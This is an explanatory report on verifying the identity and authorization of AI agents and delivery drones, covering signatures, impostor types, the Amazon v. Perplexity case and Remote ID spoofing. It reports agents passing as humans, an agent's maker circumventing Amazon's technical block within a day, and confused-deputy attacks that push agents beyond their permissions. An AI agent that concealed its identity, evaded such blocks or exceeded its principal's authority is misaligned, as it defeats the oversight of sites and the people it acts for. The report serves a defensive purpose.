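# Verifying the Identity and Authorization of Autonomous AI Agents

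## What does it mean to verify an AI agent?

An AI agent is software, or a machine controlled by software, that takes actions toward a goal without a person approving each step. Agents now browse and buy things online, and fly and drive in public. Verifying an agent means checking a claim about it from the outside, such as that it is the agent it appears to be, or that the customer it claims to shop for really sent it.

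Other fields have long had tools for verification. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an aircraft's tail number leads an inspector to its maintenance and incident history, and that a website's HTTPS certificate assures a visitor that the domain is authentic. Agents have no settled equivalent, though they are already numerous. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July 2026 figure from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare showing that more than half of internet traffic comes from non-humans, which includes simple bots as well as agents.

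The US standards agency NIST opened a project on the problem in February 2026 and is still collecting comments, according to the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI" in place of "AI"). The founding paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), limits the early work to agents inside enterprises. It sets aside external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones that a shop or a passer-by meets.

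### A shopper and a drone

Suppose a fan asks an AI assistant to buy two seats for a concert. The fan is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that offers the assistant is the provider. The ticket site is the relying party, because it must decide whether to trust the agent. The site deals with an instance, which is one of perhaps many copies that the provider is running on the same model at that moment. Chan and colleagues treat an instance as roughly one chat session with one user. They focus on this level because two instances of the same system can behave quite differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them or their users gave different instructions. An investigator would therefore learn little from a complaint that names only the assistant's brand.

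Ticket sites are a good test case because they now have to admit some automated buyers and block others. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around a seller's ticket limits by technological means or with fake identities. Alston (2026) reports in *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* that the Justice Department sued a California broker in October 2026, alleging that it had used bots and thousands of accounts to buy the tickets. But Ticketmaster now has its own app inside ChatGPT, and IQ Magazine's *Google Gemini becomes Ticketmaster’s latest AI tool integration* describes a newer integration that lets fans complete a purchase inside Google's assistant.

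The other example is a delivery drone above a residential street. Gunn (2026) reports in *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* that Amazon is extending drone delivery to nearly 500 US cities. The delivery company may be both principal and provider, and the instance is the software that flies this one aircraft. The relying parties are a resident, a police officer, and perhaps the pilot of a low-flying helicopter. They never agreed to deal with the drone and cannot ask it to log in.

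### Four questions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls for every action by an agent to be traceable to the agent that took it, the party it was acting for and the permission it held. Verifying an agent therefore means establishing which agent it is, who answers for it, what it may do and, as time passes, whether it is still in good standing. Each of these four questions needs its own evidence.

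The name a system puts in its requests is poor evidence of which agent it is, because any attacker can copy it. The relying party needs authentication, a check that the agent is the one it claims to be. But it can be unclear what counts as the same agent. Hadfield and colleagues note that developers can fork an agent into versions, clone it or merge it with another, and an identity scheme has to handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Salib and Goldstein propose a type of company, the "A-corp", whose every action carries a cryptographic signature. An observer can then see which key authorised a wire transfer without deciding whether "the same" agent persists from one moment to the next. That would usually be enough for a ticket site. It establishes less about the drone, because an identifier attached to the airframe identifies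 only the aircraft, and the operator can load new software into it overnight.

Identifying an agent does not establish who is responsible for it. A provider's signature on a purchase request shows a ticket site which company's agent sent it, but not whether the customer has already reached a four-ticket limit. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for an identity system, credits Arbel, Salib and Goldstein with the terms "thin" identity, which ties an AI's behaviour to a human principal, and "thick" identity, which tells persistent AI entities apart. Holding someone responsible mostly requires thin identity, and the link to that person need not be public. Hadfield and colleagues compare their proposed identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets a registry trace the responsible person on request. A resident who sees a drone overhead could use a similar identifier to have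 the person responsible for it traced.

Then there is authorization, the permission for a particular action. The fan can be real and the assistant genuine, and an order for twenty seats can still be unauthorised. For this reason *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) keeps ownership, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, apart from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. Several parties have a say in the limits. *Provable Authority* (2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of all the constraints on it, never their union. For the shopping agent that comes to roughly

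authority = (what the fan allows) ∩ (what the provider allows) ∩ (what the site allows) ∩ (what the law allows)

If the fan permits six seats and the site sells at most four to a customer, the agent may buy four. It must stay within both the site's limit and the amount the fan agreed to spend. Likewise, a drone company with valid papers may still lack approval for a particular street.

Any of these answers can become false within hours, for example if the fan cancels the errand or the regulator suspends the operator. *Provable Authority* therefore does not treat an earlier proof as valid outside its scope or once it is no longer fresh. The agent itself can also change, so Bengio and colleagues want model developers to signal fine-tuning and capability upgrades so that the agent is checked again.

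A service can also verify what an agent is allowed to do without verifying who it is. Many agents carry API keys or bearer tokens, strings of characters that give access to a service to anyone who presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security, warns that these strings do not prove identity.

One document can contain several answers if each has its own field. The credential in *Binding Agent ID* (2025) lists the agent's identifier, the user's identifier, the task, the scope of permission and the period of validity, and the owner signs the whole credential with a private key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would add the agent's available tools, since a new tool changes what the agent can do even if the model stays the same. But a document can't show whether it has been cancelled since it was issued, so the relying party has to check that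 elsewhere.

Few interactions require a counterparty to verify everything about an agent. In the scheme Hadfield and colleagues describe, the counterparty could ignore identity in a trivial exchange, check only that the agent has an identifier when somewhat more is at stake, and ask for proof of authorization before a large transfer of money.

### Signatures, certificates and time

Many of the online schemes rest on the digital signature, a mark that one party makes with a secret key and anyone can check with a public one. For the concert order it works like this:

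1. The provider's software generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.
2. To sign the order, the software runs the text through a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short string of fixed length. It combines that string with the private key. The result is the signature, and it travels with the order.
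3. The ticket site runs the order it received through the same hash function and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.

The signature test fails if somebody changed "2 seats" to "20 seats" in transit or signed with a different key. A passed test proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these words, but not that the signer is the key's rightful holder. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI already signs the outgoing web requests of its ChatGPT agent so that a receiving site can tell them from an imitator's.

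The test also works only if the site has the right public key, and an impostor could supply a wrong one. Certificates address this problem. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms defines a public-key certificate as a document in which a certificate authority binds an identifier to a public key and which the authority signs with its own private key. The ticket site keeps a list of authorities it trusts. It first checks the authority's signature on the certificate, then uses the agent's public key from the certificate to check the order.

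The site now has to trust the authority's diligence instead of a stranger's key, and the authority may have checked very little. A swindler who owns a web domain can get a valid certificate for it. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish verifiability from accuracy, since a relying party can confirm who issued a statement about an agent even when the statement is wrong.

Certificates and other credentials usually carry an expiry date, after which a relying party should refuse them. Revocation cancels a credential sooner, for instance when a key leaks. Checking expiry requires only a clock, but a revoked credential's signature still verifies, so the relying party has to consult a list or query the issuer to learn of the revocation. A police officer checking a drone's credential without a phone signal can do neither. Short lifetimes limit the harm from a missed revocation. If the credential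 for one ticket purchase expires after ten minutes, it can be abused for ten minutes at most.

Replay is the reuse of an old valid message. Someone captures the fan's signed order for two seats and sends it again, and the signature passes because the order is authentic. NIST states in its definition that digital signatures give no protection against this. A common remedy is a nonce, a value that never repeats under the same key. The site issues a fresh nonce, the agent signs it together with the order, and the site rejects any order whose nonce it has seen before. People who only listen to a drone's broadcast cannot issue a nonce, so they need other evidence of freshness, such as a signed time.

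### Four kinds of impostor

A counterfeit agent falsely uses another party's name. At the ticket site, it is a broker's bot that labels its requests with the name of a well-known assistant. Above the street, it is a drone that broadcasts a delivery company's identifier. Signatures and certificates can stop counterfeits, but only if the relying party checks them. If nobody does, the party whose name was used may bear the consequences. Chan and colleagues worry that overdependence on weak IDs could lead to false accusations against users, who may lack the expertise to show where the system failed.

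A clone holds a copy of a genuine credential, so checking the name more carefully does not help. The bearer tokens that NIST warns about are easy to copy, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the provider runs thousands of instances on the same key, the ticket site cannot treat two simultaneous users of that key as proof of theft. Giving each instance its own credential would make a copy easier to notice. A provider can also tie a credential to the place where the agent runs. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud does this for the agents it hosts, so that an agent cannot reuse stolen credentials. Without this protection, the relying party depends on somebody noticing the theft and revoking the credential.

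An undeclared agent passes as a person instead of forging another agent's name. Often the person has helped by handing over a password. NIST says this practice has quickly become common and makes it hard for businesses to tell agents from humans. The fan may have meant no harm, and the site may correctly identify who is responsible, but it mistakes the agent for a human and so never applies any rules it has for agents. Passing software off as people predates AI agents. In 2021 the FTC accused ticket brokers of using automated software along with hundreds of fictitious Ticketmaster accounts. CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to detect software, are becoming less effective, and Chan and colleagues had already observed in 2024 that software was getting better at bypassing them. The drone equivalent is an aircraft that flies itself while its operator presents it as hand-flown.

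The last impostor is a genuine agent that acts as if it had permissions it lacks. The assistant buys twenty seats when the fan asked for two, or the delivery drone leaves its approved area, and both pass every identity check. The agent may have misread a vague instruction, or an attacker may have manipulated it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, describes "confused-deputy" patterns, in which hostile input leads a correctly authenticated agent to use its privileges against the wrong target. The standard authorization protocol does not prevent this, even though it confirms that the token is valid and the scope is right. Better identification would help investigators afterwards, but preventing the harm requires narrow permissions and a check of each action against them.

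### What "licensed" could mean

People who ask for licensed agents may mean any of several things. In the weakest sense, a licensed agent is one entered in a registry, a maintained list that links identifiers to agents, providers or principals. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform of this kind. An entry helps establish who is responsible for the agent, as long as someone checked the details, but it need not involve any judgement of whether the agent is safe.

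Certification involves a finding about the applicant, which can take several stages to reach. For example, US drone delivery operators need an air carrier certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which takes a five-phase process, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*. By law, the FAA issues an operating certificate when it finds that the applicant "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely". This finding concerns the operator and does not by itself let a drone fly over any particular street.

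To make the flights, the company also needs permission for that activity in that place. The FAA describes the approval that ultimately enables them as an entry in the operator's specifications that covers package delivery in a specific operating area. A certified company that flies outside the area keeps its certificate, at least for the moment, but has no permission for those flights. For a shopping agent, the nearest equivalent is private permission from a seller. Ticketmaster's arrangements with OpenAI and Google amount to one seller's consent, and other sellers have no reason to honour them.

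The drone rules may soon change. Operators currently need an exemption or waiver to deliver beyond their own sight, and the FAA proposed a general framework for such flights in August 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its statutory deadline.

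## What kinds of impostor agents have been seen online?

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from data gathered by the security company Cequence. During one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software that falsely gave the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The operators were credential stuffing, which means trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk to find pairs that still work. They made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

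Cequence also found a real agent passing as a person, with all its requests labeled as coming from an ordinary desktop browser. In September a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, and a day later automated requests began reaching a large telecom carrier's websites. Within three weeks the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed multi-factor authentication (the extra check that follows a password), reviewed bills and added devices to shopping carts.

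A browser update exposed the automated traffic. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours. This suggests that a single operator was updating a fleet of cloud browsers. The jump doesn't identify the operator, and in Pogorelec's account the link to the newly launched agent seems to be based on the timing. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

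Most agent visits are more mundane than either case. Cequence took a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October. In 85% of them the agent only read pages or compared products, so a site that blocked every agent would mostly turn away visits like these. In roughly one in seven, the agent went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account, which is where an impostor could do real damage.

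These figures warrant some caution because Cequence sells bot detection, so it profits if websites worry about impostors. Pogorelec's account also doesn't name the marketplace, the carrier or either agent, which makes the cases hard for others to check.

### Why a self-declared name proves nothing

The false name in the marketplace attack was most likely in the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends with each web request to describe itself. The program's developer chooses this text, and the web's basic protocol doesn't verify it.

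Even honest software puts other products' names in its user-agent string. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical commentary, points out that Chrome's string also contains "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari". Websites have long switched features on or off based on these names, so new browsers copied the names of older ones to get the same treatment. Vivaldi and Brave, two smaller browsers built on the same code as Chrome, often send Chrome's string with little or no change. Site operators therefore can't conclude from the name "Chrome" that a visitor is using Chrome, or that another program using the name is malicious.

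Attackers use the names of AI agents because some sites give those names special treatment. DataDome, another bot-detection vendor, warns that a site that admits known crawlers by name alone gives attackers a way in. HUMAN Security, a third vendor, compared declared names with the infrastructure behind the requests and found that a significant portion of the requests using the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from other infrastructure.

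Perplexity's crawler had the highest rate of impersonation in DataDome's data, at nearly 2.4% of requests, according to TechIntelPro's *DataDome Report Finds Most Organizations Flying Blind as Agentic Traffic Surges*. Cequence's marketplace case can still be true, because an attack can overwhelm one site for a week while the average across a vendor's whole network stays low.

If a provider publishes the network addresses its agents use, a site can check whether an agent claiming to come from that provider connects from one of them. If the provider signs its agents' requests, the site can check the signature. These checks can expose agents that falsely use the name of a participating provider, but they don't help with an agent that presents itself as a person's browser, especially one that runs on the customer's own computer and connects from the customer's home.

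### What behaviour can settle

Websites can also watch how a visitor behaves. Two university groups with no product to sell have tested this, and both got very good results under controlled conditions.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test website and sent seven browsing agents to it, including ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet. Each agent made 1,000 runs, split between booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They also recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort visitors into categories. They scored it by F1, a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms and reaches 1 when there are neither.

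Classifying by technical traits of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, gave an F1 of only about 0.8, partly because three of the agents could look identical on the same computer. Classifying by typing, scrolling and mouse movement gave more than 0.99. For example, several agents pasted in whole passages that a person would type, and human typing was slower and far more irregular than any agent's. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected one.

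In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that combined behaviour with the timing and technical format of requests. It distinguished six kinds of agent from one another, from people and from older crawlers with 100% accuracy, but its F1 score was just above 0.6 when it had only three requests to analyse. A shop may have to decide whether to allow a login before it has received enough requests to identify the visitor confidently.

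Perfect scores in tests this small also leave room for many mistakes in practice. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for testing, so the test included roughly 110 of their 546 human sessions. Zero errors in 110 tries is statistically compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%. At a shop with a million human visits a day, that rate would mean mistaking almost 30,000 of them for visits by software. The human subjects were all undergraduates at one university, and the classifier might well make more mistakes with people who use a screen reader or a password manager. Wang and colleagues caution that they covered few agents and tasks, and that future agents may behave more like people.

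The vendors' evidence that conventional detection misses a lot is harder to interpret. Pogorelec reports that behavioural analysis at one consumer brand blocked 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts in 31 days, and that about 82% of this traffic scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. A Cequence blog post, apparently about the same episode, reports 3.51 million blocked "AI-agent requests". It is unclear how many came from agents in any meaningful sense rather than from simple scripts.

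Even a perfect detector would establish only that software is driving the session and perhaps which product it is, not who sent the agent or whether that person agreed to the purchase. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) acknowledges that a consumer's shopping assistant and an automated fraud operation can browse and check out in the same way and differ only in intent. A fan's assistant buying two concert seats may click through exactly the same pages as a broker's bot buying two seats through one of its thousands of accounts. The marketplace attack was easier to recognize, since no honest customer has a reason to visit only the sign-in page and fail to sign in every time.

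### How many agents declare themselves

The available evidence suggests that few agents identify themselves in ways websites can verify. Of 30 prominent agents available in 2025, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven had both a stable user-agent string and a public list of network addresses, so a site could check one against the other, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six used strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local networks, as a human visitor would.

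These counts come from public documents, not tests, so an agent whose provider never wrote its practice down would be counted as disclosing nothing. The 30 agents included 13 enterprise automation platforms, so the totals are at best a rough guide to the agents a shop is likely to encounter.

DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* similarly reports that 80% of agents fail to identify themselves properly and 80% of sites fail to verify them. These figures also come from a vendor, and what counts as "properly" is largely its judgement. The sites' failure matters as much as the agents', because providers have little reason to adopt a way of proving their agents' identity if hardly any site checks it, and some reason to avoid one if sites use it mainly to block agents.

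### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize the company's AI products in the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025.

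The case depended on how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, and the assistant works inside the user's account. Amazon therefore saw a known customer who appeared to be using Chrome, and the label gave no sign that software was doing the shopping.

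*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer's letter sent shortly before the suit, gives Amazon's version of events. According to the letter, Perplexity placed customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet in its store and asked Perplexity to identify it, but Perplexity refused. Amazon put up a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it.

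Amazon argued that it needs to know which visitors are agents so that it can monitor and restrict them. It feared that attackers could hijack the Comet assistant to reach customers' data, and complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option. It also compared Comet to apps that take restaurant orders, which it said have the same obligations (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Perplexity replied that a user's assistant has "exactly the same permissions you have", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. Educated Guesswork largely takes the user's side, noting that Amazon earns money from sponsored products that an agent might ignore. It argues that if a site could use its terms to bar agents and hold the browser's maker responsible, the site could do the same to browsers that block ads. But Perplexity's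 argument considers only the user's permission. A shop can accept a customer and still refuse the customer's software, just as a ticket site can limit how many seats a genuine fan may buy.

On 9 March 2026 a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case runs. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found a likely breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Amazon had not authorized the access, and the court did not think permission from Amazon's customers changed that. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reported that a court had put the order on hold by early April.

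The Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which the judges read as meaning a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Users had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, but Perplexity had not, since its servers never contacted Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

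Amazon's lawyer argued that the user can't be the only one accessing the store, because the shopping stops if the connection to Perplexity is cut. Educated Guesswork calls this dependence an accident of design, since a company could run a smaller model on the user's machine. But it adds that a vendor could also send its own commands through a user's browser without being asked. The origin of the traffic is therefore weak evidence of who controls the agent.

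Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The suit goes back to the district court.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. It ruled only on the anti-hacking claims, on these facts, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. That could leave Amazon enforcing its rules against its own customers. Eric Goldman, who hosts McCarthy's post, recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software, as he understands the facts, ticket brokers used to buy scarce seats. He asks whether Ticketmaster would have had to sue the brokers instead under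 the new reasoning. Goldman reads the opinion as inviting courts to examine how much a provider helps its users, and to treat the provider as the legally relevant actor past some point that nobody has yet defined.

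## What has Remote ID for drones shown?

Software can visit a website under any name, but US law requires most drones in the country's airspace to broadcast their identity by radio. The scheme, called Remote ID, also broadcasts the drone's position and that of its operator or take-off point. The FAA calls it a "digital license plate". Operators have had to comply since September 2023, although the agency said it might not penalise violations before mid-March 2024.

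### What a drone has to broadcast

The FAA's final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), treats hobby and business flights alike. It generally covers any drone that must be registered, which excludes drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less flown purely for recreation. A drone without Remote ID equipment may fly at an FAA-recognised site, usually one requested by a model-aircraft club or a school, as long as the pilot stays on the site and keeps the drone in view.

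Elsewhere an owner has two options. Most newer drones have Remote ID built in, while an older or home-made one can carry an add-on module. The messages differ slightly:

| Part of the message | Built-in equipment | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Drone's serial number, or a temporary session ID | Module's serial number |
| Drone's position, altitude and velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Where to look for the operator | Position and altitude of the control station | Position and altitude of the take-off point |
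| Time mark | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status | Yes | No |

*Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* requires built-in equipment to broadcast at least once a second and to report a position within 100 feet of the true one 95% of the time. The drone must be unable to take off if the equipment isn't working. A module doesn't have to prevent take-off, but the pilot must check it beforehand and keep the drone in sight throughout the flight. If either kind of broadcast stops during flight, eCFR's *Operating Requirement*, a continuously updated online version of the operating rules, requires the pilot to land as soon as practicable.

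The take-off point only approximates the pilot's position, since the pilot may have walked away from it. The FAA acknowledged that a phone app may not be able to identify right away which of the two locations it is showing. The session ID is meant to protect operators' privacy by replacing the permanent serial number. It was still only planned as of *Drones* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

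The Remote ID message doesn't include whether the drone has permission to fly. The FAA considered including this but decided that permissions change too often to encode. A waiver may cover a drone's flight one day but not the next, and an airspace authorization applies only to a specific time and place. Officials are supposed to use the identifier to look these up. A resident who picks up the broadcast of a delivery drone overhead can therefore learn the drone's claimed identity but not whether it is allowed to fly there.

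The European Union's rules date from 2019 and have required a similar broadcast from many drones since January 2024. The main difference is that the European message also includes the operator's registration number, which identifies the responsible person or company. An officer who receives the number still has to look it up in a register to find the name.

### Who can read the message and who can trace it

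Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the broadcast, because the FAA required radio frequencies that personal devices can pick up. Many people who commented on the draft rule objected that angry neighbours might confront pilots or that thieves might follow delivery drones to dropped packages, and some wanted encryption so that only the police could read the messages. Similar concerns led to a constitutional challenge. The FAA replied that the broadcast is public "by nature and intent", partly so that people can report a drone.

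To protect owners, the FAA shares the link between serial numbers and names only with authorised officials. For small drones in its online registry, the public can see an owner's city, state, postal code and number of drones, but not serial numbers. The FAA generally gives out an owner's name only to someone who supplies the drone's registration number, which drones don't broadcast. The protection is weaker for drones in the traditional aircraft registry, which publishes owners' names and street addresses.

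This arrangement resembles the licence plate that Hadfield and colleagues have in mind for AI agents. It works only if officials can use the registry while the drone is still around, and GAO found that most could not.

### What GAO found when it asked the police

Members of Congress asked GAO how Remote ID could help law enforcement and how it might be limited for advanced uses such as managing drone traffic. Between July 2022 and June 2024, GAO interviewed federal officials and 23 law enforcement and drone groups. It counts seven law enforcement agencies among them: four big-city or county police departments (Houston, Miami-Dade, New York and Philadelphia), a sheriff's office and, apparently, the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma and Virginia's Department of Aviation. GAO warns that this small, hand-picked sample cannot represent the country. I expect large departments like these to know more about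 drones than the average department.

The agencies knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. One local agency thought it could help but did not know how to use it. The FAA had produced videos and a handbook on drone incidents, but nothing on using Remote ID. Its officials said they had focused on getting manufacturers to comply.

Even officers who could receive the signal could not look up a drone's owner themselves. They had to send the serial number to one of the FAA's law enforcement liaison agents. The FAA had 25 such agents for the whole country in January 2024, and they also worked on drug smuggling and other aviation crime. They typically replied within 48 hours, long after a small drone's battery would have run out. All seven agencies told GAO that relying on a liaison agent would significantly delay their response. One large police department had expected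 direct access to owners' details once the rule took effect, but did not get it.

GAO made four recommendations, and by mid-2026 it had closed two of them as implemented:

- **Teach the police to use Remote ID (closed).** At a conference in March 2026 the FAA demonstrated an application that lets police see registration data for drones flying nearby. GAO relied on the presentation materials, which show that help now exists but not how many officers have it.
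- **Plan the link to FAA records (closed).** The FAA has built an interface called DiSCVR through which authorised users can retrieve registration and flight authorization data. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can use it. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, opted out and has no direct access.
- **Plan the DHS app for police (open).** DHS had estimated that it would finish by August 2025. GAO asked for news in January 2026 and was still waiting for an answer.
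- **Find a way to share drones' positions over a network (open).** The FAA says its coming rule on flights beyond the operator's sight will settle this. That rule has been under White House review since 10 July, according to Ryan.

Even a finished app would need receivers to pick up the signals. DHS told GAO that the full benefits depend on an extensive network of Remote ID sensors, which was still in early planning in 2024. Without that network, an officer has to be close enough to the drone to pick up its broadcast directly.

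### Why a false message looks like a true one

Even with a receiver and instant access to the registry, the officer couldn't tell who composed a message, because the US rule doesn't require a signature or any other form of authentication. The officer could check whether the message is in the right format and whether the serial number exists.

The FAA's original proposal included cybersecurity requirements. It would also have required drones to report over the internet to service companies, which some commenters warned would create vulnerabilities. The FAA dropped the internet reporting and, according to GAO, removed the cybersecurity requirements as a result.

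Some of the remaining safeguards could be mistaken for authentication. The rule requires error correction, which repairs damage from radio noise but doesn't detect a false message that arrives intact. It also requires tamper-resistant equipment, for which the FAA suggested anti-tamper stickers as one inexpensive option. A sticker may discourage an owner from altering a compliant drone, but it doesn't affect what other transmitters send. The time mark doesn't prove that a message is fresh, because whoever composes the message also chooses the time.

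Researchers and others have publicly shown that Remote ID can be spoofed, according to Veara, Moy and colleagues (2025), who propose a fix in *TBRD*. They worry that a drone with a false identity could look compliant, so that police respond too late. False messages could also make a registered drone appear to be somewhere it never flew, and its owner could face an investigation.

The main technical standard for Remote ID, published by the standards body ASTM, supports digital signatures. An observer needs an internet connection to a verification service to check one, but a bigger problem is that signatures are optional. If most lawful drones send unsigned messages, an officer can't treat an unsigned message as suspicious, so an impostor can leave the signature out. Signing protects people other than the signer only when a receiver has reason to expect a signature, either because the law requires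 one or because a registry records that this drone always signs.

### Identifiers that are hard to copy

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols, has published standards that would let a drone prove its identifier is its own. Under RFC 9374, from 2023, each drone has a private key and a public key, and part of its identifier is a hash of the public key. Under RFC 9575, from 2024, the drone signs its Remote ID messages and also broadcasts a statement in which its registry vouches for the identifier and the public key. A receiver that already has the registry's public key can check the statement and the drone's signatures without going online.

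An impostor could still copy such an identifier but could not produce new signatures for it. Signatures on old messages would remain valid, so the receiver also has to check when each message was sent. One signature can cover several recent messages, which saves limited broadcast space. The US rule does not require drones to sign messages or receivers to check them.

Veara and colleagues consider signatures too slow and bulky for many drones. They adapt an older method called TESLA (it has nothing to do with the carmaker), which the European satellite navigation system Galileo put into full operation in July 2025 in combination with digital signatures. In TESLA the sender uses a key first and reveals it later. Their version works roughly like this, with one message per second:

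1. Before the flight, the operator's phone picks a random key, Kₙ, and hashes it again and again to make a chain of keys, so that Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ). The last result is K₀. The phone registers K₀ with a trusted server and loads the keys for the flight onto the drone.
2. In the third second, the drone sends message M₃ with a tag, MAC(K₃, M₃), which nobody can compute without K₃. The receiver stores the message, since it can't check the tag yet.
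3. A second later, the drone sends M₄ and reveals K₃. The receiver uses K₃ to recompute the tag on M₃. If the tags differ, it rejects M₃.
4. The receiver gets K₀ and the flight's start time from the server. It hashes K₃ three times and checks that the result is K₀. It also checks that M₃ arrived while K₃ was still secret.

Delaying the release of each key allows a system in which sender and receiver use the same key to protect a public broadcast. Without the delay, anyone able to check a message could also forge one. By the time the public learns K₃, receivers will no longer accept new messages that use it. Knowing K₃ doesn't reveal K₄ either, because K₃ is the hash of K₄, and a hash is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If M₄, the message that reveals K₃, never arrives, the receiver can still get K₃ by hashing K₄ once after M₅ reveals it.

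### How well the delayed keys performed

Veara and colleagues compared the two methods on a type of small processor that existing Remote ID modules use. Computing a tag took 10 milliseconds, while computing a digital signature took 1.2 seconds, which is too long for a drone that has to broadcast every second. Based on the power they measured, each signature used about 200 times as much energy as a tag. The tag method needed 68 bytes of authentication data per message, while the signature method needed at least 139.

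The comparison somewhat overstates TESLA's advantage, because the researchers chose an unusually large signature key of 512 bits to match the theoretical strength of their tags. The type of signature in the IETF standards is only 64 bytes long and takes much less computing, at a level of security that most internet services consider ample. Using it would remove most of TESLA's saving in space, though TESLA's tags could also be shortened, as Galileo does by cutting its tags to 40 bits, or five bytes.

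The other test was a simulation in which four drones crossed a 40-metre square to opposite corners and used one another's Remote ID positions to avoid collisions. When the researchers added five fake drones by sending false messages, all four real ones changed course to avoid them, and none collided. With TBRD switched on, the drones ignored ten fake drones and flew their normal routes.

That is a good result, but it is better evidence for the registration server than for delayed keys. The simulated attacker knew the protocol and could generate a valid chain of keys, and failed only because it couldn't register the chain. Somebody therefore has to run the server and decide who may register. An observer without a connection can establish that a series of messages came from the same sender, but must wait for a connection to find out whether that sender was registered. The simulation also ran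 over an ordinary computer network, so it didn't test how well the system works on crowded radio channels.

The delay also means that for about a second, the receiver can't distinguish a forgery from a real message. A police officer can easily wait that long, but a drone moving at 15 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time, which may matter if it is trying to avoid a collision. The drone and receiver need closely matched clocks, and the system falls back to unauthenticated messages if the flight outlasts the supply of keys.

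Someone who captures the drone gets only the unused keys for that flight, whereas a stolen signing key might remain useful until somebody revokes it. The phone is the weaker point, because a thief who broke into its protected storage could obtain the secret behind the whole chain.

### Checking the position itself

A valid tag or signature shows which key produced a message, but not whether the message is true. A drone that follows the protocol would still sign a false position if its navigation receiver were faulty or spoofed, a problem that Veara and colleagues explicitly do not address.

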